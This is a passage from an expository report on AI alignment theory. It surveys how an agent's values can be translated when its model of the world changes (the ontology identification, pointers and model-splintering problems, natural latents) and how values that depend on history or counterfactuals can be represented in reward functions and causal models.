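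This φ is far from an exact transformation. If the agent stands in the middle of the five places and moves right, it arrives at place 4. Predicting this move through the old model gives place 4 a probability of only 0.36 and place 5 a probability of about 0.5, because the old corridor is too short. The error does little harm here because the agent can plan with the new model and use φ only to look up utilities.

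De Blanc required φ to depend on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone labels their states. This is sensible for a corridor, but it rules out some values that depend on who is who. Suppose the states "daughter on the left" and "daughter on the right" lead to the same observations whatever the agent does, as in the unseen swap. Then a map that exchanges the daughter and her copy scores exactly as well as one that matches each of them correctly.

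The method can handle values that depend on the past if each state includes a record of the past, but the number of states then grows quickly. Recording the last ten moves would give the five-place corridor up to 5,120 states, and de Blanc already considered the method impractical for large models. Each state in these models is also a single point with no objects inside it, so the method does not address relations or which things exist. De Blanc left "larger, structured ontologies" to others, along with continuous models, models with different time steps and agents whose sensors or motors change.

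### Counting diamonds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI alignment, proposed a goal that does involve objects. As Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes it, the task is to write a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, with unlimited computing power. (Arbital was a website for explaining technical subjects.) Yudkowsky chose diamond because it seems to have a crisp definition. The amount of diamond in a state s is:

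U(s) = the number of carbon atoms in s that share bonds with exactly four other carbon atoms.

The diamond goal is already harder than de Blanc's corridor, though it looks simpler than most human values. It involves two of the five troublesome kinds of value, changing sets of objects and relations, because the function counts whatever atoms the state contains, and whether an atom counts depends on its relations to its neighbours. It avoids the other three because any carbon atom will do, and a newly made diamond counts as much as an heirloom.

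A hypothetical agent considers only universes of classical atoms, as physicists might have described them in 1900. Its model gives each atom a type (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The programmers can define the utility function directly as the number of type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms.

The problem arises when the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, which no universe of classical atoms explains naturally. The simplest explanation available to the agent is that it lives in a classical universe containing an enormous computer, also built of classical atoms, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation. In effect, it cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon atoms, which do not exist in our universe.

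A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and would go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports that nobody has even a candidate formula for it. The step can also involve a value judgement. Once the agent learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which is heavier than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. We may know exactly which parts of a human mind a chimpanzee has and still not know how much to care about it.

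One proposed line of research is to give the agent a "transparent prior", so that it considers only hypotheses in a language the programmers can read. If a hypothesis can be any computer program that predicts the camera's output, there is no general way to find the diamonds in it. If every hypothesis has to be a causal model, the programmers can at least ask the agent to look for the cause of a picture of a diamond. In a richer language of objects and categories, they could look for a kind of thing that has six of one smaller part and bonds with four others like itself. The search program could run again each time the model changes.

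The agent could also ask its programmers what they meant. But it would then have to find the programmers in its new model, which is the same problem again if its old model described them as made of classical atoms.

A commenter on Arbital objected that the difficulty arises only from specifying the goal directly, and that nobody expects to write down human values as a function of atoms. The commenter argued that a more plausible system would learn from experience what "diamond" or "programmer" refers to, and that the process that taught it these words under the old physics could teach them again under the new physics. Six months later the commenter still considered the objection serious, and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently responded in the same way.

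I̶n̶ ordinary cases the objection is convincing.

A chemistry student who learns about protons can still recognise a diamond. But relearning the word doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts, or which person is the patient after a patient splits into two people, because the examples used to teach the word don't cover those cases. The commenter also accepts that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, and disputes only this way of describing it.

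People may disagree partly because they have different problems in mind. Rao Pärnpuu argued in a 2016 master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, that ontology identification covers several problems of different difficulty, each of which needs its own approach. Some concern the level of detail. The easiest of these are simple reductions, such as reducing temperature to the motion of molecules. Cases where many different low-level arrangements can realise the same high-level property are harder, and cases where the old and new concepts have no common measure are harder still. Other problems come from a change in the physical or social setting. This classification helps explain why a method can work well for a goal like keeping a room warm but fail for one like respecting rightful ownership.

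### Variables that may refer to nothing

The agents that de Blanc and Yudkowsky describe translate their own goals, but an AI that helps a person has to translate that person's goals, and the person's model of the world may be wrong. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) addresses this case. It treats the person as an idealised agent with a causal model, whose utility is a function of latent variables. The model uses these variables to explain observations, but nobody observes them directly. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are all latent variables in this sense, since we infer them from the light that reaches our eyes.

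People want these variables to have good values in reality, not just to believe that they do. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is happening in a remote country, but none of the pictures show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. In another, the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks it low. The AI could conclude that people mainly want genocides not to be reported.

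The AI should therefore aim at the latent variables themselves. But someone may value the happiness of ghosts, a variable in their model that corresponds to nothing in the world. If the AI uses that person's model, it will predict badly, but a better model may lack the variables their utility function takes as inputs. The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in someone's model, and what "correspond" means here. Wentworth doesn't expect every variable to have a counterpart. "Tree" probably has one, because trees form a pattern that even an alien could recognise, and examining one tree tells you something about others.

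Wentworth's causal models are more flexible than a written list of variables because they are "lazy" in the programming sense. The agent stores a rule for generating variables and computes only those it needs. It can therefore value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai whom it has never thought about. If its utility is a sum of one term per person, and its decision affects only the third person, it needs to compare only the third term. This covers people nobody has listed, but Wentworth doesn't discuss people whose existence depends on the decision.

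A reviewer of the post sees in it the problem de Blanc described, with causal networks in place of finite state models, and proposes a different way to build the agent. The agent starts with an "ontological model" that assigns a reward r to each of its states but leaves much open about how those states change. Each hypothesis the agent considers must come with an interpretation map ι from the hypothesis's states to those of the ontological model, and the reward under that hypothesis is r∘ι. De Blanc's agent instead adopts a new model first and then searches for a map.

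This design prevents ontological crises, but the agent has to fit everything it learns into an ontological model that never changes. The reviewer believes the model can be loose enough to accommodate many possible worlds. Another unsolved problem is that no observation can distinguish between some hypotheses. In the case of the daughter and her copy, two hypotheses could predict all the same observations and differ only in ι, with one placing the daughter in the left-hand room and the other in the right-hand room. The agent's values would then depend on which hypothesis it found more probable at the start.

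### When one concept comes apart into several

A concept can also fail because the world changes, even if the old model was accurate enough at the time. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death. Doctors once defined it as the heart stopping, which worked because a stopped heart always went together with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it, so a police robot that still used the old definition would arrest them for murder.

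Stuart Armstrong, one of Franklin's co-authors, had named this problem "model splintering" in 2020. He also developed a formal version, which he presented in the slides *“Generalised” models*. A generalised model has three parts:

M = (F, E, Q)

F is a set of features, such as temperature, each with its possible values. E is a set of environments, and Q is a possibly incomplete probability distribution over them. An environment can be any combination of features and values, so a feature may have no value in some environments and several in others.

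This improves on a fixed signature, where every variable must have exactly one value. If a couple has no child, the feature "the child's happiness" can lack a value. After fission, the feature "the room where the patient wakes up" can have two values. Features can also describe relations between things, or what was true at an earlier time. The formalism can represent all these environments, but it doesn't determine how good any of them are.

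When an agent moves to a more detailed model, one old environment often corresponds to several new ones. Armstrong calls this a refinement. An agent that knows only the ideal gas law sees a litre of gas at a given temperature and pressure as one environment, while a more accurate law distinguishes a litre of nitrogen from a litre of oxygen. Let q be the map that takes each new environment back to the old one it refines. A reward R on the old model then has to agree with the new reward R* wherever q applies:

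R*(e) = R(q(e))

This is the translated utility again, with q in the role of τ, except that q may cover only some of the new environments. In the rest, the equation does not constrain R*, so many rewards can satisfy it. If there is no single natural choice among them, the reward has splintered.

Armstrong illustrates this with two kinds of object borrowed from Yudkowsky. "Rubes" are smooth red cubes that don't glow in the dark, and "bleggs" are furry blue eggs that do. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each rube. As long as it meets only these standard objects, it could just as well be earning 1 point for each red object, 1 point for each cube, or a quarter of a point for each of a rube's four features. Then it meets a furry red egg that doesn't glow. This egg is worth 1 point if only colour counts, 0 if only shape counts, and 0.5 if all four features count equally.

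Fission has the same structure. The different methods of valuing two later lives, such as adding their values or counting only the better one, all agree for anyone who never divides. No amount of ordinary experience can therefore show which method matches what a person wanted.

Armstrong's slides give the example of a Croatian communist in the 1980s who was also a Yugoslav nationalist. Such a person could have strong political preferences without having to decide which loyalty came first. When Yugoslavia broke up, those preferences no longer determined a single answer.

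When an AI's reward splinters, the AI can at least notice that several extensions are possible, and then act cautiously or ask someone. Franklin and colleagues describe the goal as extending a concept to a new setting while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. This fairly describes what legislators do when they redefine death, but it isn't yet a procedure, because someone has to decide which parts of the meaning matter most. The word "natural" in the definition of reward splintering raises the same difficulty. A reward that counts every red object except one particular object also fits all the old cases, and excluding it requires a measure of simplicity, which depends on how one describes the features.

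The formalism handles changes to the set of environments well. But Armstrong acknowledges that the features are poorly integrated into its category-theoretic mathematics, and that improvements to Q are not integrated at all. As a result, the transitions from one model to another, which were the main reason for building the formalism, are "not so easy to understand".

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines translation more strictly. An ontology is a function λ that describes the AI's behaviour by a list of numbers, one for each feature. A linear ontology translation from a second ontology λ̂ to λ is a linear function Ψ with Ψ∘λ̂ = λ, so each feature of λ must be a weighted sum of features of λ̂.

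Linear translation is easy to work with, but it can miss simple relations. Suppose the host who wants two feuding cousins at different tables has only two tables. Let a be 1 if the first cousin sits at table one and 0 otherwise, and let b be the same for the second cousin. The cousins are apart when a + b − 2ab equals 1. No weighted sum of a and b gives this result, so the richer ontology would need a separate feature for the pair.

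### Concepts that every good model contains

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, identify which concepts are sure to have a translation, rather than trying to translate whatever concepts a person has. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that her variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever variables Bob uses to explain how X₁ and X₂ are connected.

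She can be sure of this exactly when Λ meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know Λ, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is an example. You can measure it in either half of a container, and once you know it, you learn almost nothing more about the exact positions of the molecules in one half from those in the other. That explains why the householder's wish for a warm room still made sense after scientists discovered that heat is not a fluid.

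The proof is short. Bob's variables must account for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. By redundancy, this includes Λ, so Bob's variables determine it. For the converse, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. If Alice's variable must be a function of Bob's in that case too, then X₁ alone must determine it. The same argument applies to X₂.

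The theorem also covers approximate cases, which include real ones. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits of remaining uncertainty. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails is more common, and then repeats the process with a second batch of 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always match, and someone who has seen only the second batch has an average of just 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

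In terms of causal abstraction, this result gives conditions under which some τ must exist. If Λ = f(Λ_B), where Λ_B is Bob's variables, then a value U(Λ) translates to U(f(Λ_B)). The theorem doesn't supply f, and Alice and Bob still have to work out which of their words refer to which latents. It also concerns only probabilities, not interventions, so it doesn't guarantee that planning with Alice's model leads to the same choice as planning with Bob's.

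The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree on the probabilities of everything that could happen in X₁ and X₂, and to divide the observations into those two parts in the same way. They may disagree about anything else. For example, early chemists and modern physicists could agree about thermometer readings at both ends of a room. But a person who expects ghosts to make noises in the attic makes different predictions from a person who doesn't, so the theorem does not help translate a goal about the happiness of ghosts between their models.

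Many of the values in this report concern things that are not natural latents. In ordinary life, a person's identity is roughly a natural latent, because your friend's face and her memories each show who she is. Wentworth and Lorell give a more general example, in which one part of a system stays the same over time while everything else gets scrambled. In the unseen swap, however, no observation shows which girl is the daughter. If both answers are equally likely, a full bit of uncertainty remains whatever you observe, so redundancy fails completely.

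The same applies to the past. A famous land seizure leaves traces in court records, family stories and old maps, so people can learn of it from several independent sources. A forgotten one may leave no trace. Someone who believes that property must have a just history cares about both seizures, but only the famous one could be a natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a natural latent doesn't always exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine the same quantity with certainty and are independent given that quantity.

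### Concepts that nobody has settled

All these approaches assume that a person's concept has a definite relation to the details of the world, even if that relation is hard to find. Sander Beckers, who helped develop the theory of causal abstraction, doubts this for a large class of concepts. He raises the point in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), while considering whether one could define counterfactuals in a coarse model by translating them into a detailed one.

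Beckers's examples include "civil war", "inflation", "being grateful" and "acting like an idiot". Each of these can be a cause. A civil war can ruin an economy, and gratitude can lead someone to return a favour. But English speakers have never decided which arrangements of particles count as a civil war, so Beckers concludes that there is no stable τ from the microscopic description to the concept. More knowledge wouldn't supply one, because it would depend on a decision that nobody has made.

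This seems right about borderline cases. Historians can know every battle and still disagree about whether a period of unrest was a civil war. It is a less convincing reason to give up on τ, since nobody disputes that the United States had a civil war in the 1860s or that Switzerland isn't having one now. Beckers allows for a partial mapping in a footnote on recent work that treats social constructs as causes. That work assumes we have at least partly decided on a mapping, and he suggests combining a partial abstraction with some remaining vagueness.

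A partial τ can still guide some choices. Suppose an agent considers every acceptable way of completing the map and acts only when the same option is best under all of them. In the fission case, raising the right-hand life from 0 to 4 is worth between 0 and 4, depending on the view. No view gives it a negative value, so the agent can accept the improvement if it makes nothing else worse. If it lowers the left-hand life by 1, the views disagree about whether to accept it, and the agent needs someone to decide.

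Beckers's argument is in some tension with natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell point out that small children learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that the structure of the world limits what a word could mean to a short list. Beckers's examples are mostly social concepts that adults argue about. Both can be right if "tree" is close to a natural latent and "being grateful" is not. That would make values harder to translate, since many of the things people care about most are more like gratitude.

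If speakers have to make these decisions anyway, a system could give them that role from the beginning. *Constituting What Counts* (2026), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes an "asymmetric translation interface" between people and AI systems. It uses a distinction from formal ontology between endurants, which persist through time (a person, a house), and perdurants, which unfold in time (an illness, a sale). People would decide which endurants there are, and the machine would infer the perdurants that involve them. The paper justifies this division by arguing that people are accountable for what matters in a situation, an argument that does not depend on machines being unable to make such judgements.

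For fission, this would mean that people decide whether the patient has become one person, two people or neither, and the AI then works out how each life will go. This would make the value judgement explicit instead of leaving it inside τ. But it depends on people being able to say which thing is which. The mother who didn't see the swap can tell the machine that she wants her own daughter to be safe, but she can't tell it which room her daughter is in.

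## Values that depend on the whole course of events

Ann has a coin at noon, and Ben has it at one o'clock. Most people would want to know what happened in between, because Ann may have given Ben the coin or he may have taken it from her bag.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick built an account of justice on the difference between end-state and historical principles. Under an end-state principle, such as "everyone should have an equal share" or "total welfare should be as high as possible", whether a distribution of goods is just depends only on who ends up with how much. Under a historical principle, it also depends on how people got what they have. In Nozick's theory, you are entitled to something if you acquired it fairly when nobody owned it, or if someone who was entitled to it passed it to you voluntarily. A further principle covers how to correct past injustices.

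In Nozick's best-known argument, a society starts with whatever distribution of wealth you consider just, and a million people each pay the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain 25 cents to watch him play. He ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. Nozick thought the new distribution must also be just, since people freely gave away money that was theirs. G. A. Cohen replied that the fans may agree to the price of a ticket without agreeing to the power that a large fortune brings, which also affects people who never bought a ticket. Someone who agrees with Cohen can still think that getting money by theft is worse than getting it as a gift. Nozick also pointed out that nearly everyone judges punishment historically, because you can't tell whether a prisoner's situation is just without knowing what the prisoner did.

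Suppose a model's state s records only who has the coin. The final state is the same after the gift and after the theft, so every utility function U(s) gives both the same value. Real final states usually differ, because Ann either remembers giving the coin away or notices that it has gone, but this difference doesn't explain what is wrong with the theft. If Ann never notices and Ben forgets, many people would still say that the coin is hers.

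### Originals and duplicates

Psychologists have found that people care about origins from an early age, and not only where justice is involved. In *Children Prefer Certain Individuals Over Perfect Duplicates* (2008), Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom used a conjuring trick to convince young children that a machine could make a perfect copy of any object. In the first study, children who had brought an attachment object, such as a blanket they slept with, were less willing to accept a copy in its place than children who had brought a favourite toy. In the second, children often valued an object that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than its copy, but they did not prefer the original when the object was valuable for a different reason.

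The blanket case may show only that children care which blanket is theirs, a question of identity through time. The case of the Queen's possession is better evidence that they care about history, because they had no earlier attachment to the object.

George Newman and Bloom's *Art and Authenticity* (2012) reports five experiments in which adults judged the value of originals and duplicates in imaginary cases that varied the kind of object and how it came to exist. Newman and Bloom traced the extra value of original art to two facts about its past: the artist performed a unique creative act and physically touched the object. These experiments show what people say about imaginary sales, and they can't show that anyone is right to value origins. But a method for translating human values has to handle the values people actually have.

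### Adding memory to the state

The standard repair is to let the state remember. Let c be 1 at any step where somebody takes the coin without its holder's consent, and 0 otherwise. Add one bit m, "taken without consent", which starts at 0 and follows this rule:

m at the next step = 1 if m = 1 or c = 1, and otherwise 0.

If each theft is worth −10, the value of the whole history is −10m, with m read at the final step, so the value again depends on a single state. The final state after the gift is (Ben has the coin, m = 0), with value 0, and the final state after the theft is (Ben has the coin, m = 1), with value −10.

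One bit is enough for this story, but the result is odd if Ben returns the coin, since m stays at 1. A better memory stores the rightful owner, who changes only when the current owner agrees to a transfer. The value is −10 if the holder and the owner differ. This also works if Cal steals the coin from Ben, because giving it back to Ben doesn't make Ben the rightful owner. Nozick's principle for correcting injustices requires more information than this, since it depends partly on what would have happened without the theft.

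Computer scientists use the same repair when they train agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. The usual model is a Markov decision process: the agent is in some state s and takes an action a, and the two together determine its reward and the probability of each next state. *LANTERN* (2026) describes how to add a memory ω that takes finitely many values. A function L attaches a label to each state, and a rule δ updates the memory when a new label appears. The probability of moving from (s, ω) to (s′, ω′) is

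T(s, a, s′) if ω′ = δ(ω, L(s′)), and otherwise 0,

where T is the original transition probability. So the memory keeps a record of events without changing what happens.

In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent earns 1 for bringing gold to a market and 1.1 for bringing platinum. The reward arrives at the market, so the memory has to record which metal the agent collected earlier. An agent doesn't need the rest of its history once it has the right memory. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves that, for goals that such a memory can track, some policy that looks only at the current state and the memory does as well as any policy that looks at the whole past. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.)

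### Favours and other things that need counting

Suppose Ann and Ben are friends, and Ben wants to have returned exactly as many favours as he has received. No finite memory can represent this value if the friendship has no fixed end.

To see why, suppose there are only k possible combinations of state and memory. Consider k + 1 histories in which Ann does Ben 0, 1, 2, and so on up to k favours, and he does none for her. At least two of these histories must end in the same combination. Call their numbers of favours i and j. Now let Ben return i favours in each. He is then even with Ann in the first history but not in the second. But the two histories started this last stage with the same combination, and the same things then happened in both. They therefore still have the same combination, so no function of state and memory can give them different values.

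If the friendship lasts at most 100 favours, the modeller can use a counter that runs from −100 to 100. Alternatively, the modeller can let one variable take any whole number, though many definitions of a causal model require every variable to have a finite range. In practice a small counter may be enough, since few people who are hundreds of favours behind care about one more or less, though exact counts matter more for debts.

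A variable with infinitely many values can also encode the entire history as a single number. Every value over histories then becomes a function of the current state, because that state contains everything that has happened. But this makes planning impractical, since the number of possible histories grows as quickly as it did with de Blanc's corridor. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) identifies this growth as the main difficulty in planning with preferences that depend on the past. The solution is again to find a smaller summary of the past. If the agent's options depend only on that summary, then under some technical conditions the agent can still plan one step at a time.

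### What rewards on single steps can express

An agent can handle the coin example without remembering the theft, by subtracting 10 when the theft happens and adding up its rewards at the end. A sum of rewards can therefore express some values that no function of the final holdings can.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can communicate to a learning agent using only rewards that each depend on a single step. The agent adds these rewards up, discounting later ones by a factor γ. The designer could describe a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. For each kind of description, Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any such reward function.

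One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose each action in exactly one of the states. Picture a robot that alternates between a kitchen and a hall whatever it does, and that presses a red or a green button in each. Alice wants it to press red in one room and green in the other, and she doesn't mind which way round. Let K(red) be the total discounted reward from always pressing red in the kitchen, and define K(green), H(red) and H(green) in the same way. Then:

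[K(red) + H(green)] + [K(green) + H(red)] = [K(red) + H(red)] + [K(green) + H(green)]

The left side is the sum for the two policies Alice likes, and the right side is the sum for the two she doesn't. If both good policies achieve the highest possible total, the bad ones must too, so no reward can make only the two good policies best.

Another example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. In both examples, the right reward for a step depends on another step, and giving the agent memory fixes the problem. If the grid robot remembers its first move, Alice can penalise every later move that differs from it. Memory doesn't help with a third example, in which the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches.

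To estimate how often a task has no suitable reward, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, usually with four states and three actions. They sampled 200 sets for each setting, and in nearly every setting, some had no suitable reward. Their algorithm can check a task in advance by turning it into a set of linear inequalities. In polynomial time, it either produces a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They left rewards that depend on history to future work.

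A later paper, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, allowed for agents that see only part of their environment and that use their whole history to choose actions. As *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) reports, its main theorem states exactly which preferences a reward on single steps can represent. They must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth condition called temporal γ-indifference. The fifth condition reflects how discounted sums work. If U(x, A) is the value of a first step x followed by a future A, and r(x) is the reward for x, then U(x, A) = r(x) + γU(A), and therefore:

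U(x, A) − U(x, B) = γ[U(A) − U(B)]

So a shared first step can shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse their order. Ordinary fairness violates this. Handing Ben ten pounds is better than keeping the money if the first step was borrowing ten pounds from him, but worse if the first step was lending him ten pounds. To represent this preference, a modeller has to put the debt into the state.

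*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies three classes of task: those with several objectives, those that involve an attitude to risk, and "modal" tasks, which depend on what the agent could have done. For each class, it replaces Abel and colleagues' single counterexamples with the exact conditions under which a reward on single steps is enough.

### Why memory does not settle abstraction

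A low-level model with the right memory can express the value, but an abstraction map τ may still lose it by merging two histories with different values, just as it lost the difference between the pills when one tasted foul. This happens if τ drops the memory. For example, if τ keeps only the current holder of the coin, it merges the gift with the theft. Making τ keep the memory too would prevent this, but the high-level model may then be unable to predict how the memory changes.

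For example, suppose Ben has two identical coins. Ann gave him the first, and he stole the second. He now gives one of them to Cal, who cares about not having stolen property. The low-level model follows each coin separately, while the high-level model only counts how many coins each person has. Let the value be −10 if Cal has a stolen coin and 0 otherwise:

| Low-level action | Coins held (Ben, Cal) | Stolen coins held (Ben, Cal) | Value |
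|---|---|---|---|
| Ben gives Cal the first coin | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Ben gives Cal the second coin | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | −10 |

If the high-level model contains only the numbers of coins, τ merges the two outcomes and loses the value. Adding the numbers of stolen coins preserves the value, but the high-level intervention "Ben gives Cal one coin" then has two possible results, and no equation in the high-level model can determine which one occurs. Total cholesterol fails in the same way. The modeller can fix this by splitting the action into "give a stolen coin" and "give an honest coin", but the simple coin-counting model then becomes one that tracks where each coin came from.

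Courts face this problem when they trace stolen money through a bank account. One old rule treats the first money paid in as the first money paid out. This rule gives the high-level model a definite equation, but it is a convention, not a fact about the account.

An abstraction can also remove time. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) connects processes that unfold over time with ordinary causal models of the equilibrium they eventually reach, and describes these models as compressed versions of the processes. Two treatments might bring a patient's blood pressure to the same stable level, one smoothly and the other after a month of fainting. A model of the equilibrium correctly predicts the long-run effect of both, but it can't represent the patient's reason for preferring the first.

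### Infinitely many variables

Some extensions of causal models make values over histories easier to state. In *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, Peters and Halpern (2021) note that a process in continuous time needs a separate variable for every instant. Ordinary equations are poorly suited to such a process because there is no last instant before noon, for example, so an equation for the state at noon can't simply refer to the state one step earlier. Their generalized structural-equations models directly specify the possible outcomes for each allowed intervention and each set of outside circumstances, without requiring an equation for each variable.

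Peters and Halpern give an example close to the case of Ann's coin. Suzy plays a game with two shells, one of which hides a dollar. She turns one over, and then the house turns over the other. Both shells end up face up, but she wins only if hers hid the dollar. If the model's only variables are the two shells and her winnings, no equation can compute the winnings, because the shells end up the same whether she wins or loses. A generalized model can attach a different outcome to each of her actions. Peters and Halpern note that an ordinary model could do the same with an extra variable for her choice, but they find that variable redundant. Attaching outcomes to actions works only for acts that the model treats as interventions. If somebody else stole the coin last year, the model still needs a record of the theft.

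In another example, a capacitor breaks if its charge ever exceeds 6. If the operators do nothing, the charge is 4 − 4cos(t/2), which passes 6 just after time 4 and peaks at 8. If they reset the charge to zero at time 4, the current keeps flowing and the charge climbs even higher, to about 9.4. If they stop the current between times 3 and 4, the charge never rises above about 4.3. Whether the capacitor survives depends on the whole course of events, so you can't tell from the charge at one moment, which may have passed 6 earlier and come back down. In a generalized model, "the charge never exceeds 6" is a function of an outcome, because an outcome contains the charge at every instant. These models also allow variables with infinite ranges, so Ben's count of favours can grow without limit.

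Peters and Halpern define equivalence only between models with the same signature, so they give no map τ from a detailed model to a coarser one, and no abstraction that preserves such values. One could probably state the condition for an exact transformation here, since it refers only to the outcomes of interventions, but checking it might be difficult. *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables* (Halpern and Peters, 2022) gives a formal language and axioms for these models. When an intervention can have infinitely many outcomes, two models may satisfy the same formulas in that language and still have different outcomes, so agreement on every formula does not guarantee agreement on every value over histories.

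### Causal models with temporal logic

*Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2025) keeps the structural equations but evaluates them step by step. Each variable's value depends on values at the previous step, and every intervention has a specified time. The paper combines this with temporal logic, whose operators express statements such as "this was always true" and "this has been true since that happened". The combined language can express that nobody has ever taken the coin without consent, or that this would have been true if Ben had stayed at home at step 3.

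Gladyshev and colleagues illustrate their framework with a medicine that works only if the patient takes it on two consecutive days. The recovery variable is 0 if the patient is ill, ½ after one dose, and 1 once the patient has recovered. The middle value records that the patient took a dose the day before. They prove that any finite delay can be handled by adding variables in this way. If an effect depends on something that happened five steps ago, extra variables can pass the old value along one step at a time, and the model grows at most roughly with the square of its original size. But the variables have finite ranges, so the models can't represent an unlimited count of favours.

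The framework comes closer to an abstraction that preserves histories, because it defines two ways for different models to match. Two models are temporally equivalent if they agree on a set of shared variables at every step, under any interventions on those variables. Any value that depends only on the history of the shared variables then carries over exactly. But the shared variables must have the same values in both models, so temporal equivalence doesn't cover a map that merges values, as when τ adds up pills or coins.

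The other definition allows the models to run at different speeds. A model with a step of one second can match a model with a step of one minute if they agree at every sixtieth step of the one-second model. This is enough for the paper's example, in which someone has to finish an eight-hour task before the weekend, but not for all values over histories, because the definition ignores what happens between the matching steps. If Ben takes Ann's coin and puts it back within the same minute, the one-minute model may show that she had it all along.

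Gladyshev and colleagues leave open how to define simulation between two such models, where each step of one corresponds to a step of the other. They also suggest studying their models with Rubenstein and colleagues' exact transformations. A definition that combined simulation with exact transformations could require the map τ to preserve every formula a person cares about, as well as the effects of interventions.

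### Keeping only what a property needs

*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) defines an abstraction that preserves one kind of fact about histories. The method starts with a property and merges states that share the same reasons for satisfying or violating it. In the paper's example, an electric taxi carries passengers around a grid and can recharge at one corner. One such property is "the taxi never runs out of battery". Even a three-by-three grid gives 93 states, and a hundred-by-hundred grid gives about ten million.

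The paper studies whether the agent ever reaches a certain set of target states. For example, whether the battery has ever been empty depends on the whole history, but in a very simple way. The method merges states into groups, and no group may contain both target states and other states, so merging preserves the distinction between them.

After merging, someone still has to decide how the coarse model behaves when the original states in a group behave differently. Averaging their behaviour can give an answer that is too low or too high. In a small example from Schmidt and colleagues, the best achievable probability of reaching the target is 0.6, but one way of merging and averaging gives 0.5 and another gives 1. They therefore also consider a version in which an imaginary second player chooses which of the merged states the agent is really in. They prove that the true probability always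 lies between the value obtained when this player works against the agent and the value obtained when it helps. In their experiments these two bounds often coincided, and in those cases the coarse model gave the exact answer.

This method could be combined with memory. If a model of Ann, Ben and the coin includes the bit m, and the target is every state with m = 1, then the probability of reaching the target is the probability that a theft ever happens. If the coarse model gives bounds of 0.2 and 0.3 for that probability, and a theft is worth −10, the expected value lies between −3 and −2. The method still can't handle the unlimited count of favours, because it needs a finite set of states.

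The abstraction has two drawbacks. First, Schmidt and colleagues currently have to solve the full model to find the reasons for a property, which removes much of the benefit of having a smaller model. They hope to approximate this step, and found that reasons taken from a small version of a problem often shrink a larger version well, though the resulting policies are sometimes much worse. Second, someone has to state the property in advance. In the taxi example, the passenger doesn't affect whether the battery runs out, so the method merges states where the passenger is waiting with states where the passenger is on board. A planner that uses the merged states can keep the taxi charged, but it can't assign any value to having picked up the passenger.

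## Values that depend on what would have happened

Some values depend on what would have happened as well as on what did. Imagine two servants who both do as they please all their lives. Both have good-natured masters, but the first servant's master could have had her whipped whenever he liked, while the courts would have stopped the second servant's master from doing so. The same things happen to both women, yet many people would say that only the second is free.

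Harm, safety and fairness can also depend on what would have happened. Being harmed usually means ending up worse off than you would have been otherwise. Someone who crosses a motorway blindfolded and survives was lucky but not safe, because slightly different traffic would have killed him. A rigged lottery is unfair because the losers had no chance of winning, even if it has the same winner as a fair one.

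Philip Pettit gives a general account of such goods in his 2015 book *The Robust Demands of the Good*. A fair-weather friend may give you all the help you ever need if helping you never becomes inconvenient, but a real friend would have helped even if it had. Pettit argues that many goods similarly require somebody to provide a simpler benefit, such as help or the truth, both as things are and across a range of ways they might have been. On his view, freedom also requires that others could not have interfered with you even if they had wanted to.

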